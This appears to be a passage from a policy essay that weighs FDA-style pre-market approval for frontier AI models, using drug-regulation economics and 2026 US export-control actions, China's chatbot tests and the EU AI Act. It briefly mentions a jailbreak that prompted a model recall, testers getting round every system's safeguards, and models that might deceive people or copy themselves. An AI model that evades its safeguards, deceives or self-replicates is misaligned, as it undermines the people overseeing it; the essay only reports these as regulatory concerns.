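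An AI authority might face the opposite imbalance. A developer would lose money every week it waited for approval and would complain loudly, while the victims of a computer break-in might never learn that an AI model had helped the attacker. Seidman notes that politicians tend to provide too little protection when the victims of a danger are hard to identify.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the cost of a 1962 law that made companies prove that their drugs worked. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active chemical. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. Peltzman used trends in prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, so he attributed the whole drop to it.

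Losing 25 drugs a year would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of a new drug would have fallen as doctors found out. On average, new drugs kept their market share for at least four years, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss, excluding any effects on drug safety, was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

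But steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works, since doctors had spent years prescribing many of the products that later failed the FDA's review. Many of those products combined older chemicals, while Peltzman's main estimate covered only new ones.

Peltzman also blamed the law for everything his model could not explain. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists other possible causes. Scientists may have already made the easier discoveries, thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, and advances in toxicology had added expensive tests that companies might have run even without the law.

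To separate the law's effect from these other causes, the three economists compared the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science but faced lighter rules. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug, which accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost. The law therefore slowed innovation, but probably by less than Peltzman thought.

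The pharmacologist William Wardell compared which drugs patients could get in Britain and the United States. According to an update of that work in Regulation's *Rx* (1979), three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The gap became known as the *drug lag*. The FDA first told Congress that Americans were not missing any valuable drug, but in 1974 it conceded that some of the missing drugs were somewhat more effective, safer or more convenient.

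One of Peltzman's examples shows how hard it is to measure the harm caused by delay. He told a Senate hearing in 1973 that Americans could not get practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

### Faster reviews

The drug lag has since reversed. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports that the United States was the first country to authorize 71% of the novel drugs the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* reports that the median review of cancer treatments approved in the 2010s took 200 days at the FDA and 426 days in Europe. A strict approval process can therefore be fairly quick if the regulator has enough staff and a deadline.

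A 1992 law lets the FDA charge companies for reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under this law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

That upper limit relied on side effects reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. An epidemiological estimate attributed at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease to the painkiller Vioxx. If 44% of those patients died and each lost 16 years, Vioxx alone took about 620,000 years of life, twice the highest estimate of the benefit. A slower review might not have stopped Vioxx, so the faster reviews may not be to blame. But the calculation shows that the harm from one wrong approval of a very popular product can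 outweigh the benefits of years of good decisions.

### How strict should a trial be?

The FDA usually allows an ineffective drug the same 2.5% chance of passing a trial whether the disease is mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

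An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also called *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. The method scores each disease from 0 to 1 by how much death and disability it causes among people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of a useless drug score 0.07 for every disease. The method then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total expected harm to patients from taking useless drugs and from missing or waiting for good ones. For patients with pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is much worse than taking a useless one, so their best trial is smaller and easier to pass.

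The results depend on the assumption that half of the drugs entering these trials work. Suppose 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer are tested in trials that pass 28% of useless drugs and 99% of good ones. If half of them work, 495 good drugs and 140 useless ones pass. If only one in ten works, 99 good drugs and 252 useless ones pass. Most of the approved drugs would then be useless, and a stricter threshold would be better. The method also leaves out the money that patients spend on useless drugs.

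An AI authority could likewise set different standards for different dangers. It might accept a fairly high risk of false approval when the worst outcome is bad legal advice, and a much lower one when the model might help someone make a biological weapon.

### A simple rule for AI

Whether a gate for AI is worth the delay can be put as a rough formula. The gate pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *m* × *B*

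Here *p* is the chance that a model has a serious defect, *d* is the chance that the test finds it, and *L* is the loss if nobody finds it. The delay in months is *m*, and *B* is the benefit the model would bring each month beyond what people already get from older models.

Suppose 2% of models have a serious defect, the test finds half of these defects, and a missed one costs $100 billion. Requiring the test before release then prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $1 billion per model. If the model would bring $0.5 billion in benefits a month, the test is worth the delay only if it takes less than two months.

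These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of them for a frontier model. The rule omits false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 10% of sound models and each flagged model waited three more months, the delays would cost another $0.15 billion per model on average. The rule also omits the option of withdrawing a model after release. A gate is less valuable if withdrawal can prevent most of the loss.

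### The case against any gate

Critics think supporters of approval badly underestimate how much harm delay does. Out of Control points out that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop and get approved, while an AI model is often obsolete in 10 to 15 months. A three-month review would use up 20 to 30 percent of such a model's useful life.

Delaying a drug mostly hurts people with one disease, but the essay argues that delaying a model could slow work across the whole economy, because the same model can read medical scans, speed up the search for new drugs, detect fraud and give expert help to people who cannot otherwise get it. No reviewer could add up all the benefits, partly because users keep finding new ones.

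The abilities that worry regulators can also protect people. A model that can break into a computer network can also find the network's weaknesses so its owner can repair them. If the authority holds that model back, defenders must work without it, while attackers can still use foreign or stolen models. A three-month review could also erase the best closed models' entire lead over Chinese open-weight models.

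People also turn to substitutes while they wait. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that the cost of delaying COVID-19 vaccines included the potentially harmful remedies, outside the FDA's control, that people tried in the meantime. People waiting for a reviewed AI model could similarly use an open-weight one with no safeguards.

Large companies can pay for lawyers and withstand a long wait more easily than a startup or a university laboratory can. Drug regulation offers some evidence that approval rules therefore favor large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies as the rules tightened. The AI Now Institute, which sees approval before sale as potentially the strongest point at which to regulate, also says that the FDA's hurdles hinder competition.

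Finally, officials could use pre-market approval for political ends. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in 2026 that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike, and that the temptation is greater when the product writes about politics. *Out of Control* adds that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

### How to shorten the wait

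Supporters can reply that most of a drug's delay comes from trials that follow patients for months or years. AI testers can run many copies of a model at once, and a hard test may take only days, as the British test of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability did. Building such a test can take months, but testers can do that before a new model arrives.

An approval requirement could also apply only to the most capable models, which would spare most startups and university laboratories. It would still burden a small company trying to catch up with the leaders, and open-weight developers whose models crossed the capability threshold.

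The authority could also release a model in stages, starting with hospitals and the people who defend computer networks. In the example above, if these early users received 40% of the model's benefits during the review, each month of delay would cost $0.3 billion instead of $0.5 billion, and the break-even point would rise from two months to more than three. Even *Out of Control* describes early access for network defenders as reasonable.

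A case from 2026 fits parts of both arguments. After the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable, the model was offline for almost three weeks. The Cato Institute reports that it came back with new guardrails that limit its abilities and switch to weaker models more often. The government had acted within weeks, and the product had changed. But Cato complains that outsiders don't know what made the model too dangerous or what made it safe enough to return, so they can't tell whether the interruption prevented any harm. Customers also lost a service they were using, and it could do less when it returned.

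Cato opposes FDA-style approval, but it thinks a formal process would at least have provided public reasons and a chance to appeal, so its complaint is partly an argument for a better approval process.

### What the two sides disagree about

The table changes one number at a time in the example and shows the longest delay that would still be worthwhile.

| Assumption | Expected loss prevented | Longest worthwhile delay |
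|---|---|---|
| The original example | $1 billion | 2 months |
| A missed defect costs $1 trillion | $10 billion | 20 months |
| Withdrawing the model would prevent 90% of the loss | $0.1 billion | 6 days |
| The test finds only 10% of serious defects | $0.2 billion | 12 days |
| The model brings $5 billion in benefits a month | $1 billion | 6 days |

Much of the disagreement is about the size of *L*. Somebody who expects AI to cause fraud and bad advice will see little reason to wait months for approval, while somebody who thinks a model could help start a pandemic may accept a delay of more than a year. Nobody can settle this from history, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale.

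The benefits of AI are uncertain too. AI Now objects to "breezy assertions that AI is inherently innovative". Critics of approval, like its supporters, rely on a large number that nobody has measured.

The two sides also disagree about whether the harm can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not open weights, so an open-weight model could warrant a longer review than a hosted model with the same abilities.

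The quality of the test matters as much as the size of the loss, because the formula multiplies them. Tests are better at showing that a danger is present than that it is absent, so *d* is probably low for the dangers that are hardest to trigger. A longer delay does not help if the authority's testers have nothing useful to do during it. Better tests would make a delay easier to justify, and faster tests would shorten it.

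## Checks on AI that already exist in the United States, China and the European Union

The United States, China and the European Union have each built parts of a pre-market review system for AI, but no government reviews frontier models the way the FDA reviews drugs. In 2026 US officials held back new models even though they had no licensing law. China makes public chatbots pass a test before launch. The European Union has the most detailed law, but it lets most makers of high-risk AI assess their own products.

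### An order that ruled out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, partly in response. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary review.

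The government would run a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and the NSA director would decide whether the model was a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners" chosen jointly with the government. The test covers only hacking, so it would not detect whether a model could help with biological weapons.

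Section 3(c) rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30 days.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners before the public gets it. The Brennan Center also asks what happens if officials still object when the 30 days run out. As written, the order would let the developer release the model anyway.

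### Nineteen days offline

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. In a June 12 letter to Anthropic, it barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

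The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, nobody could release new models.

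That argument is fairly strong, because Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and a jailbreak matters more when the model is more capable. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the government's evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to.

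A second letter on June 26 allowed a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to about 20 companies the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that on July 7 officials cleared the model for a public launch on July 9.

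No published order forced OpenAI to wait those 13 days, but the company had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

### A framework that stayed secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies worked largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

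Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either term. One person familiar with the process told Axios that the definition depended on trusting developers to know when they were making a frontier model. During the government's 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. These measures would address some of the risk from use inside the company.

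The framework excludes open-weight models and has no process for publicly reporting incidents. Soon afterward, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials were thinking of adding open models.

More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and no court had ruled on that claim as of early November.

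The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, naming partners cleared to use a model before its release. So the government was still approving early users months after it had lifted the controls on Anthropic.

In late September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of six large technology companies also signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It resembles the private audits that food retailers demand of their suppliers, except that no buyer requires the AI audits.

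### Drug approval without the paperwork

The 2026 restrictions gave the government a power close to the FDA's veto over new drugs, but without most of the rules that set out how a drug company can win approval.

| | Drug approval | Frontier models in the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 1938 law, amended in 1962 to require approval | An export control law, plus an order that disclaims licensing |
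| Standard | "Substantial evidence" that the drug works, explained in public guidance | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Evidence | Trials that the company must run | Developers' and government tests, with no published list of what is required |
| Reasons | A letter explaining each refusal; the FDA now publishes many of them | A private letter to Anthropic without specifics |
| Appeal | A hearing at the FDA, then a federal court | No set route; Anthropic negotiated |

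The missing standard probably matters most. A drug company can design a trial years in advance because it knows what the trial must show, and much of the FDA's influence comes from that preparation. An AI developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing what counts as passing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, argued that "nobody knows", including the administration, what a company must do to get a license.

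Critics with very different politics agree that the arrangement is in effect a licensing system. Adam Conner argues this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and thinks Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, but he objects to a president using that power alone and in secret. Officials could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave the other out, or hold back one company's model while its competitor launched. In a later article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has done some of the best public testing.

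The libertarian Cato Institute, which likes this informal system even less than FDA-style approval, objects that the industry had no warning that the government might respond with export controls. The Brennan Center doubts that the agencies can do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed head. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of the government's testing, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

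Critics also suspect favoritism because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export controls, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also had to wait. But the administration has not published its reasons, so it cannot easily disprove the suspicion.

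The administration argues that the danger was real and needed a quick response. Kessler told Congress that the government assesses frontier models independently and that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. The need for speed is a fair argument, since writing a public standard takes months and Anthropic's models were already in use. But it explains keeping the framework secret in November less well than it explains the June 12 letter. A government can classify its test questions and still publish who decides, by when, and how a company can object.

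### What a licensing law would have to survive

A formal US licensing regime would need a clear statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to show clear authorization from Congress before claiming powers of great economic and political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

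The export control law is a weak basis for licensing AI. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

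An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Such suits are hard to win because Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Free speech is the other obstacle. Courts are especially hostile to a *prior restraint*, which is a government ban on speech before anyone has heard or read it. The FDA rarely faces this problem when it refuses a drug, because a pill is not speech. A language model writes text, and its weights are a kind of computer file that people publish, so refusing to approve one could be challenged as a prior restraint.

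The courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software code or chatbot output. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required an export license to publish his encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were a prior restraint. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

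A law aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into networks, would probably stand a better chance than one aimed at the opinions in its output. Developers who publish open weights may have the strongest objection, because the law would restrict what they can publish.

A system can be unconstitutional even if the government calls it voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court ruled the scheme unconstitutional. If courts treated AI models like books, a company could make a similar argument about a request backed by the threat of export controls.

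*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) offers some guidance on designing a lawful system. Maryland required a license to show a film. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court quickly and prove the case there. In drug approval, by contrast, the company must prove its drug is safe and may have to wait years. If judges applied *Freedman* to AI, Congress could still allow short emergency orders that officials must justify, like those in the FRONTIER Act, but it would have trouble making every developer prove safety first.

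### China's test for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service able to influence public opinion, a category that in practice includes most chatbots. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

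In China, the company tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial branch of the regulator. The branch then runs its own tests, and the national office makes the final decision. An app that only connects to an already registered model needs a simpler provincial registration.

A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, describes the company's tests. It lists 31 risks that the company must write questions about.

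| Question set | Minimum size | Questions used in a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything, because the test includes questions the chatbot should answer. Some of these are about China's political system, history and culture, so it cannot avoid those subjects.

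Eight of the 31 risks concern violations of "core socialist values". They include inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the country's image, and promoting terrorism and pornography. Another nine are forms of discrimination, and the remaining 14 include leaks of trade secrets, invasions of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Control of political content is therefore the test's most distinctive aim, though many of the other risks would also appear on a Western company's list.

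The regulator seems to take the political part very seriously. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning models in bulk, often about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the paper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the company had to consult its peers and guess what to change. A test with published pass marks can therefore still leave developers guessing if the examiner also uses secret questions and gives few reasons for its decisions.

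The test is much less useful against catastrophic risks. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for those dangers. The 90% mark would be far too lenient for such dangers, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

China's registration test has permanently kept few products off the market. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. The test did cause delays at first. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Since then, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best closed models, so the test has evidently not done them serious harm. It also does little to control what they publish abroad. A company can filter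 a chatbot's answers in China, but someone who downloads the same model's weights can run them without the filter.

### Europe's declarations and missing standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies the system behind the CE mark to AI. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for a longer list of *high-risk* uses. These include selecting job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and helping the police assess evidence.

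The maker of a hiring program, for example, must identify the program's risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The maker then carries out a conformity assessment, which makers can do themselves for most uses on the list. It checks its quality system and technical file against the law, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

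Under EU law, two kinds of AI system may need to be examined by a notified body, an outside certifier for riskier products. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as an elevator, follows that product's usual procedure, which includes a notified body if the product law requires one. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can assess their own systems only if official European standards exist and they follow them fully. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

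EU lawmakers relied on self-assessment partly because few outside certifiers had experience with AI. Providers, who have the greatest interest in a pass, therefore judge their own systems. But the Act punishes false declarations and lets national authorities inspect files and withdraw products.

It also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work much the same way.

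The system depends on technical standards. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the standards are supposed to define what that means for, say, a program that screens job applicants. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline and released their first draft, on quality management, for public comment that October. The missing standards were the Commission's main reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules, and the EU changed the dates in 2026.

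| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged for the original bans |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

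General-purpose models have separate rules, which don't require a conformity assessment, CE mark or notified body. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that the largest models pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose this risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

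A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, normally before release, and to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The AI Office does not approve the model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a recall and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

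As a result, a program that ranks job applicants will need a formal assessment before sale, while a model that might help someone attack a power grid needs none. This fits the AI Now Institute's view that approval is better suited to AI with a particular use than to a general-purpose model, though it looks backward at first.

### Which premises held

Enforcement was easy for closed American models, although Carpenter and Ezell had expected it to be one of the greatest obstacles to an approval system for AI. Two models went offline worldwide on the day a single letter arrived, and an informal request was enough to limit another. These methods worked because the companies had known addresses, large businesses to protect and control over their own weights. They would not work on an open-weight model after release, and the US framework does not cover those models.

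The United States could enforce its decisions about AI before it had settled how to define the product, what standard to use for the tests or what procedure the decision-maker should follow. As a result, developers have learned to consult the government first, but they still don't know what evidence would satisfy it.

China's experience supports the idea that testing a general-purpose model against a limited list of harms can make approval workable. China could do this largely because examiners can recognize most of the harms it chose by reading the model's answer. For example, an examiner can read a paragraph about Xi Jinping and immediately decide whether to allow it. But researchers in Massachusetts needed 153 volunteers and a laboratory to find out whether a paragraph about viruses would actually help a beginner.

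The EU passed the AI Act before it had the standards needed to apply it. When the standards were late, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months. The delay spared companies from having to meet requirements nobody could measure, but it left buyers and job applicants without the promised checks during that time.

None of the three has an assessor independent of both the developer and the political leadership. A cabinet secretary signed the American letters. The Chinese regulator is also an office of the Communist Party. In Europe, most makers of high-risk AI will assess their own products, and the Commission, which oversees frontier models, is a political body that also wants Europe's AI industry to grow.
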